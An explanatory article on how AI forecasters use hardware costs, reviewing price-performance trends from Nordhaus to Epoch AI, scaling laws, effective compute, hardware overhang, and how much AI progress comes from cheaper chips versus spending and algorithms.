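# Hardware costs in AI forecasting, and whether new hardware causes sudden jumps in capability

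## Why do AI forecasters track the cost of computing?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) track the cost of computing because developers build AI systems by running enormous amounts of arithmetic on specialised chips, and systems built with more computation have usually been better. If forecasters know how much computation a dollar buys, how fast that amount grows and how much developers will spend, they can estimate when a system of a given size will become affordable. Many forecasts of advanced AI start from such an estimate.

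*Research topic*, an agenda from the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, noted that many people base their predictions on hardware while others don't, and that little research had examined who was right. By 2025 the case for tracking computation was stronger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published that year, names computation ("compute"), data and algorithmic efficiency as the key factors behind past AI progress, and argues that all three will plausibly keep growing near their historical rates for another five years. Compute is the easiest of the three for outsiders to measure, because chips have published speeds and at least roughly known prices.

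### What a chip does with a model

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with text. The text is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A chip turns the tokens into numbers, multiplies those by the parameters and adds up the results, layer after layer, until it has a probability for each possible next token. Each multiplication or addition of numbers that can have a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

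Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out how many of these a model needs. Running it takes about two operations per parameter for every token: one multiplication, one addition. Training takes about six. The chip makes the same forward pass, compares the prediction with the token that really came next, and then works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much as going forwards. (The count ignores a cost that grows with the length of the text, small for the models they studied.)

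Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is its training compute. Inference compute is the computation used to run the model afterwards, here about 200 billion operations per token. The developer pays for training once but for inference at every use. On these figures, inference costs more in total than training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on.

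FLOP is the number of floating-point operations a computation takes, and FLOP/s is the number a chip does each second. Price-performance is the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys, usually measured in FLOP/s per dollar.

Performance per dollar depends on how performance and cost are measured. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) covers graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, and measures their speed on 32-bit numbers, which are precise to about seven significant digits. Modern training mostly uses shorter numbers, which chips handle faster. *Chip performance per dollar*, from the research institute Epoch AI, adjusts for this by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on, so doubling the speed by halving the length of the numbers doesn't raise a chip's score. Both measures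 use the chip's purchase price and theoretical peak speed. They leave out electricity and cooling, and real programs rarely reach the peak speed.

### From dollars to effective compute

Forecasters also need a way to count better methods. If a new technique reaches the same performance with a tenth of the operations, a developer who adopts it is in much the same position as one who has ten times the chips. Algorithmic efficiency is the name for this gain, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as the efficiency gain multiplied by training compute. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool, adds the money: investment and price-performance together give "physical FLOP", and an adjustment for better algorithms gives "effective FLOP". In one line:

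effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, or close to 10¹¹ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so if the chips average a third of their peak speed, each dollar of hardware yields about 10¹⁸ operations in a year. A developer who buys $100 million of chips and trains one model on them for that year gets about 10²⁶ operations. With algorithmic efficiency set to 1 in this base year, effective compute is also about 10²⁶.

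Now suppose that a few years later the developer spends three times as much, each dollar buys twice the operations, and new methods need only a fifth of the computation. Physical compute has grown 6-fold, to 6 × 10²⁶. Effective compute has grown 3 × 2 × 5 = 30-fold, to 3 × 10²⁷, though no single factor contributed more than a 5-fold gain.

The identity is a bookkeeping device, and its main weakness is that it treats hardware and software as perfect substitutes. AI Impacts raised the possibility that human-level AI needs both a certain amount of hardware and certain developments in software, so a surplus of one would not make up for a lack of the other.

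Hardware and software progress are not independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds at larger scales, some of the apparent improvement in software is a result of more hardware. But the experiments were small, and the paper's estimates for modern training runs extrapolate to roughly 100,000 times their scale.

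Distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one, cuts the compute needed to match the larger model. But it doesn't by itself give the developer the higher capability that a real increase in compute would bring.

### Yearly growth, doubling times and factors of ten

Sources quote growth in several ways, so the same trend can sound slow or fast. A quantity that grows by a factor g each year doubles in log 2 ÷ log g years and grows tenfold in 1 ÷ log₁₀ g years. At 49% growth a year, g = 1.49, so the quantity doubles in 1.7 years and grows tenfold in 5.8. The yearly rates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and the tenfold times are calculated from them.

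| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold gain | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | 0.17 |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 2.5 years | 0.40 |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 1.4 years | 0.70 |

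Orders of magnitude are handy because you can add them instead of multiplying factors. In the example above, 3 × 2 × 5 becomes 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.7, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude, and it is easy to see which factor contributed most.

Small errors in a yearly rate also grow as forecasters project it further ahead. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% for the yearly growth in chip performance per dollar. A tenfold gain would take about seven and a half years at the low end of that range and about four and a half at the high end.

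### Why equal gains need equal multiples

Computing costs help forecast AI progress only if extra computation has reasonably predictable effects. Forecasters' confidence that it does, such as it is, comes from regularities known as scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and recorded the loss of each, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. When they balanced data and parameters sensibly, the loss was proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05, and the pattern held over eight orders of magnitude.

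With an exponent that small, the loss falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts 11% of what remains. Halving the loss under this formula takes about a million times the compute.

The law is a fit to data, and nobody has derived it from first principles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a general form that includes a minimum loss, and calls it a local empirical model because the slope varies with experimental conditions. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) treats why loss follows a power law as an open question. One popular suggestion is that the pattern comes from the training text, where word frequencies also follow a power law. Without a settled explanation, it's hard to predict where the pattern would stop.

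Loss is also not what most people care about, which is whether a model can do useful things. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure that more directly. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) and fitted a capability number to each model and a difficulty number to each benchmark, so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, applies the same method on a different scale. Within a family of models trained in the same way, they treated capability as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute:

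capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the methods. With the average k of 0.168 (using natural logarithms), a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units, whether from 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations or from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart. If methods had not improved, compute would have had to grow about 500-fold to cover that distance. This estimate is rough because it rests on three families of four models each, all from Meta's LLaMA series. The highest k among them gives a multiple of about 200, and the lowest gives about 6,000.

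If each equal step in capability requires multiplying computing by the same factor, a developer who gains one step by raising its budget from $100 million to $1 billion would need $10 billion for the next. Budgets cannot keep multiplying indefinitely, so the price of computing matters. Cheaper chips provide part of each increase without extra spending, and better algorithms provide another part.

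A slowdown in compute growth could also slow algorithmic progress and gains in capability. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) observe that training compute and the "time horizon" both grew at constant exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. The time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. In their model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, and the time horizon grows in proportion to compute growth. This result depends heavily on the assumption that software cannot improve itself without more hardware. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities recently improved over a year in which training compute did not grow much, which is hard to explain if progress comes mainly from scale.

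### Fast, accelerating and sudden

People who argue about whether AI will "take off" often mean different things by the term. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes how the debate shifted from whether progress would be fast or slow to whether it would be continuous or discontinuous.

Progress can be both fast and predictable. According to Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, the best score on the index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. A forecaster who drew that line early would not have been surprised by later scores. The same is true of a quantity that multiplies by five every year, such as training compute, because its growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

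Progress accelerates when its trend gets steeper. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, after which the capability of the leading models grew 1.95 times as fast as before. Their method also detected acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so the break is weak evidence on its own. METR's time horizon began growing faster in the same year, which supports the finding, though perhaps less than it seems to. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that capability has no natural unit and that a shared measurement flaw could explain both results.

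AI progress can speed up for reasons other than hardware. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR reported in November 2026 that benchmark scores for the models of the AI company Anthropic had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and it attributed most of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI.

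A jump, or discontinuity, is a single advance that takes progress well above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it delivers at once, and gives the example of a 2007 advance in computer chess worth a little over five years. The old growth rate may then resume, making the jump a one-off step. A feedback loop in which each AI system speeds up work on the next is not strictly a jump, because each step is only a little quicker than the last, though it could look like one to people living through it.

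Real data can show a jump and an acceleration together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On three of four measures, the data were best described by a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. The other three draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers had concentrated their training and can check answers automatically.

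Hardware could contribute to a sudden jump in AI capability in two ways. First, a new kind of chip or a collapse in prices could quickly multiply the number of operations available per dollar, though capability might still rise gradually. Second, chips could keep getting cheaper at their usual pace, but researchers could find a much more efficient method when data centres already hold a great deal of hardware. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate. Existing hardware that could train or run much stronger AI as soon as the software exists is called a hardware overhang, and it might allow one discovery to cause a sudden jump without any new chips.

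## How fast has computing become cheaper?

Since the Second World War, the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown tenfold roughly every four to eight years. A tenfold gain took only about three years in the late 1980s and early 1990s, but more than ten years for much of the hardware on sale in the 2010s. Researchers' many estimates of the trend often differ, even for the same years, because they chose different machines, prices and speed tests.

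### From hand calculation to the personal computer

The economist Nordhaus compiled the longest series in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which covers the prices and speeds of 253 ways of computing, from pencil-and-paper arithmetic to the PCs of 2006. He assigned a computing power of one to a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. No single test suits both an adding machine and a PC, so he chained several together. He used addition time for the earliest devices, formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory for mid-century computers, and standard suites of programs for modern ones. To check that errors had not built up along the chain, a colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary PC. Its measured speed was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times hand speed, close to the index's figure of 4.1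 × 10¹¹.

Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a unit of computing power fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Nearly all of the fall came after about 1944, when Nordhaus finds a break in the trend. Before then, the cost fell slowly if at all.

Nordhaus quotes logarithmic growth rates, which look smaller than ordinary percentages when growth is fast. His rate of 64% a year after 1980 means each dollar bought 1.9 times (e⁰·⁶⁴) as much computing as it had a year earlier. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes 3.6 years, compared with a little over six years between 1945 and 1980. The slowest post-war decade in his data is 1975–1985, when a tenfold gain would have taken nearly 11 years, and the fastest is 1985–1995, when it took three years.

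In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom used computer prices and speeds compiled by John McCallum to measure a hardware trend, which they needed to estimate when computers could simulate a human brain. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), they found that MIPS (millions of instructions per second) per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 5.9), while floating-point operations per second per dollar grew tenfold every 7.7 years (6.5 to 9.2). The intervals do not overlap, so the measured rate can depend considerably on the kind of operation counted.

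Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, extended another dataset to 2014. In that dataset, MIPS per dollar grew by about 14 orders of magnitude over 74 years, or tenfold about every five years, and then tenfold every four years after 2000. From these sources and a Wikipedia table, AI Impacts concluded that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century.

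These studies share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Nordhaus took many of his post-war speeds from McCallum, as Sandberg and Bostrom did. Muehlhauser and Rieber's dataset derives largely from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose figures Nordhaus also used in an earlier version of his study. Only two of the sources AI Impacts reviewed had data after 2002, and one was the Wikipedia table, which AI Impacts called dubious.

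### A slower stretch, 2005 to 2022

By 2017, computing no longer seemed to be getting cheaper at its earlier rate. AI Impacts (2017) examined two datasets on GPUs, which were then the cheapest source of computation. One combined peak 32-bit speeds with launch prices, mostly for Nvidia and AMD chips, and implied a tenfold gain in computation per dollar every 10 to 16 years. The other tracked Passmark benchmark scores against current shop prices and implied a tenfold gain every 12 years.

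When announcing the result, Grace (2017) described the underlying figures as a mess. Noise that hardly matters in a trend across fifteen orders of magnitude can completely hide a few years' progress. AI Impacts also warned that its researchers looked for errors whenever a result seemed unbelievable, so the remaining errors probably favour believable results.

In a larger study in 2022, Epoch AI fitted a single exponential to the 32-bit speed per dollar of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), a tenfold gain every 8.2 years. The GPUs with the highest speed per dollar in each month improved more slowly, doubling every 2.95 years. GPUs that researchers used for machine learning improved faster, doubling every 2.07 years, but the difference from the full set was not statistically significant. Epoch AI suspected that this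 group improved faster because laboratories moved towards better GPUs as their budgets grew.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, took the same GPU data and allowed the trend to change in 2015. It did. A tenfold gain took about seven years before that date and about 12 after it, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 20 years for the later period. Epoch AI's single line therefore averages a faster stretch and a slower one, and the slower one fits AI Impacts' estimate fairly well. (Coyle and Hampton print base-10 logarithms with a percent sign. Their "8% a year" for recent GPUs means about 21% more computing per dollar each year.)

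Their main aim was to extend Nordhaus's work on CPUs (ordinary processors) to 2022. They matched benchmark results to chip prices and found a much sharper slowdown. Averaged over four benchmarks, a tenfold gain in performance per dollar took about 5 years in 2000–2005 and 11 years in 2005–2015, and would take about 70 years at the 2015–2022 rate. The last number is unreliable because one of the four benchmarks showed computing becoming more expensive. Without that benchmark, the figure is about 26 years. Either way, anyone who tracked only CPUs in this period would have missed most of the progress available to AI developers, who had moved to GPUs.

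### What the average dollar has bought since 2023

Most of these studies compare chips on a list, so a model that hardly anyone bought can count as much as one that filled whole data centres. Epoch AI's current series instead measures what buyers got for the money they actually spent on AI chips. For each quarter Q from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025:

performance per dollar (Q) = Σᵢ [TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ(Q)] ÷ Σᵢ [priceᵢ × unitsᵢ(Q)]

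Here i runs over 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. TPPᵢ is the "total processing performance" of chip i, its peak speed in bit-operations per second (operations times bits per number). The term unitsᵢ(Q) is Epoch AI's estimate of how many of chip i were sold in quarter Q, and priceᵢ is one representative purchase price in constant 2025 dollars. The numerator is the total performance sold, and the denominator is the total money spent. The ratio is the chips' average performance per dollar, weighted by each chip's share of spending.

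In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $60 billion on chips. The average dollar bought 2.3 times the performance it would have bought in H100s, Nvidia's earlier flagship, at their 2025 price. That is about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, up from 5.6 × 10¹¹ at the start of 2023. Nvidia's GB300 accounted for $32 billion of the spending and gave 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar. The GB200 accounted for $15.5 billion and gave 1.76 times. Google's TPU v6e gave 5.88 times, but it accounted for only $1.6 billion, so it had little effect on the average.

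Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year comes from an exponential fitted to the twelve quarters, but growth was slow at first and then fast. Until mid-2024, average performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year, because most spending still went to the H100 and the closely related H200. Then Nvidia began selling its Blackwell generation, the GB200 and GB300. Their share of spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to almost 80% at the end of 2025, while performance per dollar grew by close to 100% a year.

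Neither full year's growth was close to the 49% average. Chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more than those bought in 2024. Between the first and last quarters, a span of eleven quarters, performance per dollar grew 2.5-fold, or about 40% a year. The fitted line gives a higher rate because there was so little growth in the early quarters. Epoch AI's quarterly figures also imply growth of only 2% or 3% between the last two quarters, by which time most buyers had already switched to the new generation. The series covers only one change of chip generation, so its average depends heavily on when in the period that change happens. A forecaster who uses 49% is assuming that the next generations will bring similar gains and arrive about as often.

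The table gives the main estimates in one unit. The times for Nordhaus, Coyle and Hampton, and Epoch AI's 2023–2025 series are converted from their published rates.

| Source | Hardware and measure | Period | Years for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Computers, chained tests | 1945–1980 | 6.2 |
| Nordhaus | Computers, chained tests | 1980–2006 | 3.6 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Computers, MIPS | Since the 1940s | 5.6 |
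| Sandberg and Bostrom | Computers, floating point | Since the 1940s | 7.7 |
| AI Impacts | Mixed | About 1990–2015 | 4 |
| AI Impacts | Cheapest GPUs, 32-bit peak | 2011–2017 | 10–16 |
| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs, 32-bit peak | 2006–2021 | 8.2 |
| Coyle and Hampton | Same GPUs | 2015–2022 | 12 |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, benchmarks | 2015–2022 | About 70 |
| Epoch AI | AI chips sold, bit-operations | 2023–2025 | 5.8 |

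### Why published rates differ

Some of the spread in the table reflects real changes in the pace of progress, and much of the rest comes from choices about what to count.

Number format is probably the most important of these for AI. A 2019 study by Bergal, summarised by Epoch AI, found that GPU speed per dollar doubled every 4.4 years on 32-bit numbers, every 3.0 years on 16-bit numbers, and every 1.8 years on 16-bit numbers with a combined multiply-and-add instruction. Epoch AI distrusted the 1.8-year figure, which rested on nine data points, and found no significant difference between 16-bit and 32-bit trends in its own data. AI Impacts found that performance per dollar on 64-bit numbers did not improve in five years and even got worse. Chip designers seem to have sacrificed performance on long numbers, which their main customers didn't need, to speed up calculations on shorter ones.

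Nvidia launched the P100 in 2016 and was selling the GB300 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold (using unrounded figures), or 49% a year over nine years. That matches the recent average, which makes it less likely that the average merely reflects the Blackwell launch.

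The 200-fold figure counts bit-operations. If we counted plain operations instead, and compared 16-bit arithmetic on the P100 with 4-bit arithmetic on the GB300, the same chips would show an 800-fold gain in speed and about a 145-fold gain per dollar. Three-quarters of each apparent gain would come from the change of format.

The gain can also be smaller than 37-fold when both chips use the same number format, because a chip may handle more bits per second in some formats than in others. Suppose the GB300 managed only two-thirds as many bit-operations on 16-bit numbers as on its shortest ones. With 16-bit arithmetic on both chips, it would be about 133 times as fast and provide about 24 times as much computing per dollar. Only developers who can train a model on short numbers without harming it get the larger gain.

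Real programs fall short of a chip's peak speed because chips wait for data from memory or from each other. AI Impacts guessed that this gap is a fairly constant factor. If so, it would reduce how much computing a dollar buys but not how fast that amount grows. But Epoch AI warns that performance on a given workload can differ substantially from the specifications.

Benchmarks avoid the problem, but their results depend on what they measure. Coyle and Hampton used some tests that record how quickly a machine finishes one task and others that record how many tasks it completes in a given time. After 2015, the cost of floating-point computation rose by about 15% a year on the single-task tests but fell by about 9% a year on the multiple-task tests. The results differ because CPUs had gained more cores, which help when there are many tasks to share out but do little for a single one. AI calculations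 split up easily, so the falling cost is more relevant here.

Price is no easier to measure than speed. Epoch AI's catalogue of over 180 AI chips records release prices, taken partly from news coverage and price archives. Our World in Data bases its own series on that catalogue. For the spending series, Epoch AI tried to estimate what buyers actually paid, using reported deals and executives' statements. It estimated that the H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The series holds every other chip's price constant, so it misses later discounts on those chips.

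Rental prices for computing have changed differently from hardware prices. By AI Impacts' estimate, computing in the cloud cost around a hundred times as much as buying the hardware in 2015, and the rental price had roughly halved by late 2017. Coyle and Hampton tracked the cost of renting Amazon's servers in Britain and found the steepest fall around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market, so a forecaster would have been wrong to attribute that fall to a leap in chip technology.

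Sellers' margins have a similar effect. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google and Amazon mostly use their chips themselves or rent them out, so Epoch AI prices those at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. This makes Google's chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. If spending shifted from Nvidia to Google, average computing power per dollar would rise even if neither company improved anything.

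Nvidia could make computing cheaper by giving up its profit, but this gain could happen only once. Commenters on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about how large it would be. One cited reports that profit made up 80% to 90% of the sale price and expected a tenfold gain if scarcity ended. Another replied that such figures leave out the cost of research and perhaps of testing and packaging chips. In the financial year to January 2024, Nvidia had revenue of $61 billion and operating income of $33 billion, so it could have cut prices by a little over half and broken even. That would have roughly doubled performance per dollar.

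Estimates of price-performance also depend on whether a series follows the best chip or the average purchase. The TPU v6e offers about 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, 2.5 times the average at the end of 2025. A forecast of what all developers together can afford should use the average, while one for the best-placed developer should use a figure closer to the best chip's, provided that developer can get the chip.

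Finally, the chip accounts for only part of a computer's price. Nordhaus found that in late 2005 an $809 Dell PC contained a $218 Intel processor. The other parts had probably not become cheaper as quickly, which is one reason official price indexes for computers fell much more slowly than his index of computing power. Epoch AI's prices cover only the chip or its module, not the rest of the server.

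Inflation matters less over short periods than over long ones. Without adjusting for it, Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year becomes 45%. Nordhaus finds that over a century and a half, computing became about seven trillion times cheaper relative to other goods, but 73 trillion times cheaper relative to wages.

### Exponential, or faster than exponential?

All these rates are based on the assumption that computing gets cheaper exponentially, at least for a while. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has argued that the doubling time shrinks over the long run. If he is right, forecasters who extend the trend of the last decade or two will underestimate how fast computing will get cheaper, and their error will grow with every year they look ahead.

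Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the idea on six measures of progress, among them MIPS and MIPS per dollar. They fitted a curve that includes the ordinary exponential as a special case:

y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, α and β set the starting level and initial growth, and λ sets the shape of the curve. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary exponential e^(α + βt). When λ is negative, the doubling time falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero and the formula gives infinite performance.

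λ was negative and statistically significant for all six measures, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the plain exponential. Because infinite performance is physically impossible, they took the result as a reason to doubt that past trends could last. They could not say which faster curve was correct. Two exponentials joined at a break fitted about as well, as did Kurzweil's preferred double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. The curves nearly coincide over the period with data but diverge widely afterward.

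If progress was slow until the 1940s and roughly exponential afterwards, a single exponential will fit the whole century badly even if progress hasn't accelerated since the war. Nordhaus's figures by decade look more like this than like steady acceleration, since growth slowed from 1945 to 1985, jumped, and then eased. Nagy and colleagues also used a dataset published in 2006, so the slow years that Coyle and Hampton later measured could not affect their result. They included only machines that set a new record, so their data track the best available technology but are a poor guide to typical hardware.

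Supporters of the faster curve reply that a slowdown in one technology is normal. The blog post *transcending moores law* (2009) describes each technology as an S-curve that rises slowly, then rapidly, then levels off, while a longer trend continues across successive technologies. On this view, studies of GPUs measure only the GPU's own curve. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* makes this argument from Kurzweil's chart, which begins in 1900. It adds one point, a $270 AMD graphics card from 2023, and finds that the card is still on trend. Its curve has a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023 and projects roughly a 1,000-fold gain by 2030, compared with about 10-fold for an ordinary exponential.

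It is reasonable to think that new computing technologies take over from old ones, since this has happened several times, but the data points are harder to defend. Muehlhauser and Rieber could not find the sources for a later version of Kurzweil's chart, or tell whether he had adjusted it for inflation. Their own figures showed an ordinary exponential trend continuing. The new data point covers only a graphics card, not a whole computer, and the author chose that card because it was unusually good value.

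When commenters on the post pressed him, the author added a table of other chips, but it mixes 8-bit with 16-bit speeds, and the speeds of general-purpose circuits with those of circuits built only for AI arithmetic. One commenter pointed out that the table lists Nvidia's RTX 4090 at 83 trillion operations per second, although its specialised circuits reach 661 trillion on 8-bit numbers. An eightfold difference in one chip's rating is large enough to hide several years of progress or to falsely suggest that much progress.

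The forecast was loose, and its author acknowledged fitting the curve by eye. A doubling time of 0.93 years gives about a 185-fold gain over seven years, while a 1,000-fold gain in that time needs an average doubling time of 0.7 years. Another commenter, a former chip designer, noted that successive hundredfold improvements in Wikipedia's price data had taken 6, 9 and then 11 years. These figures show a slowdown, but they come from a later version of the same table that AI Impacts had found unreliable.

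Newer data allow a partial test. A 1,000-fold gain in seven years requires performance per dollar to grow about 2.7-fold a year, and a 10-fold gain requires about 1.4-fold. Epoch AI measured 1.49-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, and even the Blackwell surge only approached a doubling. So far, the data fit the ordinary exponential much better. But three years is a short test, and a supporter of the faster curve could fairly object that Epoch AI's figure tracks the average purchase, while the claim was about the best hardware available.

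## How much of AI's progress has come from cheaper hardware?

Since 2020, cheaper hardware has accounted for roughly a fifth of the growth in the computation used to train leading language models. Most of the rest came from developers spending more. Cheaper hardware accounts for a smaller share of overall AI progress, because better algorithms have also contributed. That share is harder to estimate because some of these algorithms work well only with a lot of computation.

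### Spending and cheaper computing

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing 5-fold a year and training cost 3.5-fold. This implies that operations per dollar grew about 1.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 3.5). On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 78% of the growth in compute and cheaper computing for 22%. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. If the same proportions applied throughout that period, spending grew about 1,300-fold and operations per dollar about 8-fold.

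The 1.4-fold figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate that chip performance per dollar grows 49% a year, but this is partly a coincidence, because the chip estimate starts only in 2023.

The 1.4-fold remainder can also include things other than cheaper chips. A developer can get more operations per dollar from the same hardware by keeping its chips busier, or by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, since training compute counts operations whatever the length of the numbers. The remainder also depends on how costs are estimated. Epoch AI lists longer training runs as a source of compute growth, alongside more chips and better ones. A longer run counts as more spending if the estimate includes a charge for each hour a chip runs, but it looks like cheaper computing if the estimate assigns the full price of the chips to one run.

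Small errors in the inputs have a large effect on the share of compute growth attributed to cheaper hardware, because that share is whatever growth in spending doesn't explain. If training cost had grown 3-fold a year, cheaper hardware would account for nearly a third of compute growth. The split also doesn't show how much compute would have grown without cheaper hardware. If chips had stayed at 2020 prices, developers might have spent less because each dollar bought less, or more to make up the difference.

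### The price of a given score

Training compute doesn't capture improvements in algorithms. One way to include them is to measure how fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) does this for the cost of running models.

The token prices, from April 2024 to November 2025, came from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tracks AI models. Each was the price charged by the model's cheapest provider. The number of tokens each model used on each benchmark came from Epoch AI. Multiplying the two gave the cost of running the benchmark, including the many extra tokens that reasoning models produce. The largest sample, for a knowledge and reasoning test called GPQA-Diamond, had 138 prices for 93 models. The smallest, for the programming test SWE-bench Verified, had 21 prices.

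For each benchmark they fitted this equation:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

Here logit(score) is ln[score ÷ (1 − score)], which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price at a fixed score, so if the logarithm is natural, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year.

The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Among these, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on OTIS Mock AIME, a mathematics test. On SWE-bench Verified it fell 4.7-fold a year, but the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen at all.

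Some of this fall could come from sellers cutting their margins. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, so competition should keep its price close to cost. Prices for open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mathematics test. Comparing these with the trends for all models suggests that competition contributed a factor of about 1.2 a year on GPQA-Diamond and 2.5 on mathematics.

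Gundlach and colleagues then assumed that hardware costs fall 30% a year and divided the open-weight trends by 1.43. They attribute the remaining 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold trends to algorithms, a term they use broadly to include better data and distillation. On these figures, cheaper hardware explains about 21% of the logarithmic fall in price on GPQA-Diamond and 15% on mathematics.

The divisor seems slightly wrong, because the cited Epoch AI estimate is a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, which amounts to a 23% fall in cost. Correcting this would raise the algorithmic gain to about 3.6-fold, while using Epoch AI's newer hardware rate of 49% would lower it to about 3.1-fold, but neither would change the conclusion much.

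The choice of models matters far more. When the regression includes every open-weight model, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score falls only 1.2-fold a year, less than the assumed gain from hardware alone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were optimising for other things, such as speed. The rate also depends on the level of performance. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores but 1.7-fold in the lowest, where cheaper hardware could explain about two-thirds of the fall.

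Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, as new models grew larger and reasoned for longer. Among the best-value models, scores on GPQA-Diamond improved about half as fast when price was held constant, and the reduction was smaller on the other two tests. So some of the recent improvement in scores came from spending more each time a model runs.

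### Algorithms that need scale

Dividing out the effect of hardware gives a clean result only if an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach also led *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which tests whether this holds for training. It starts from a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and examines where those gains came from.

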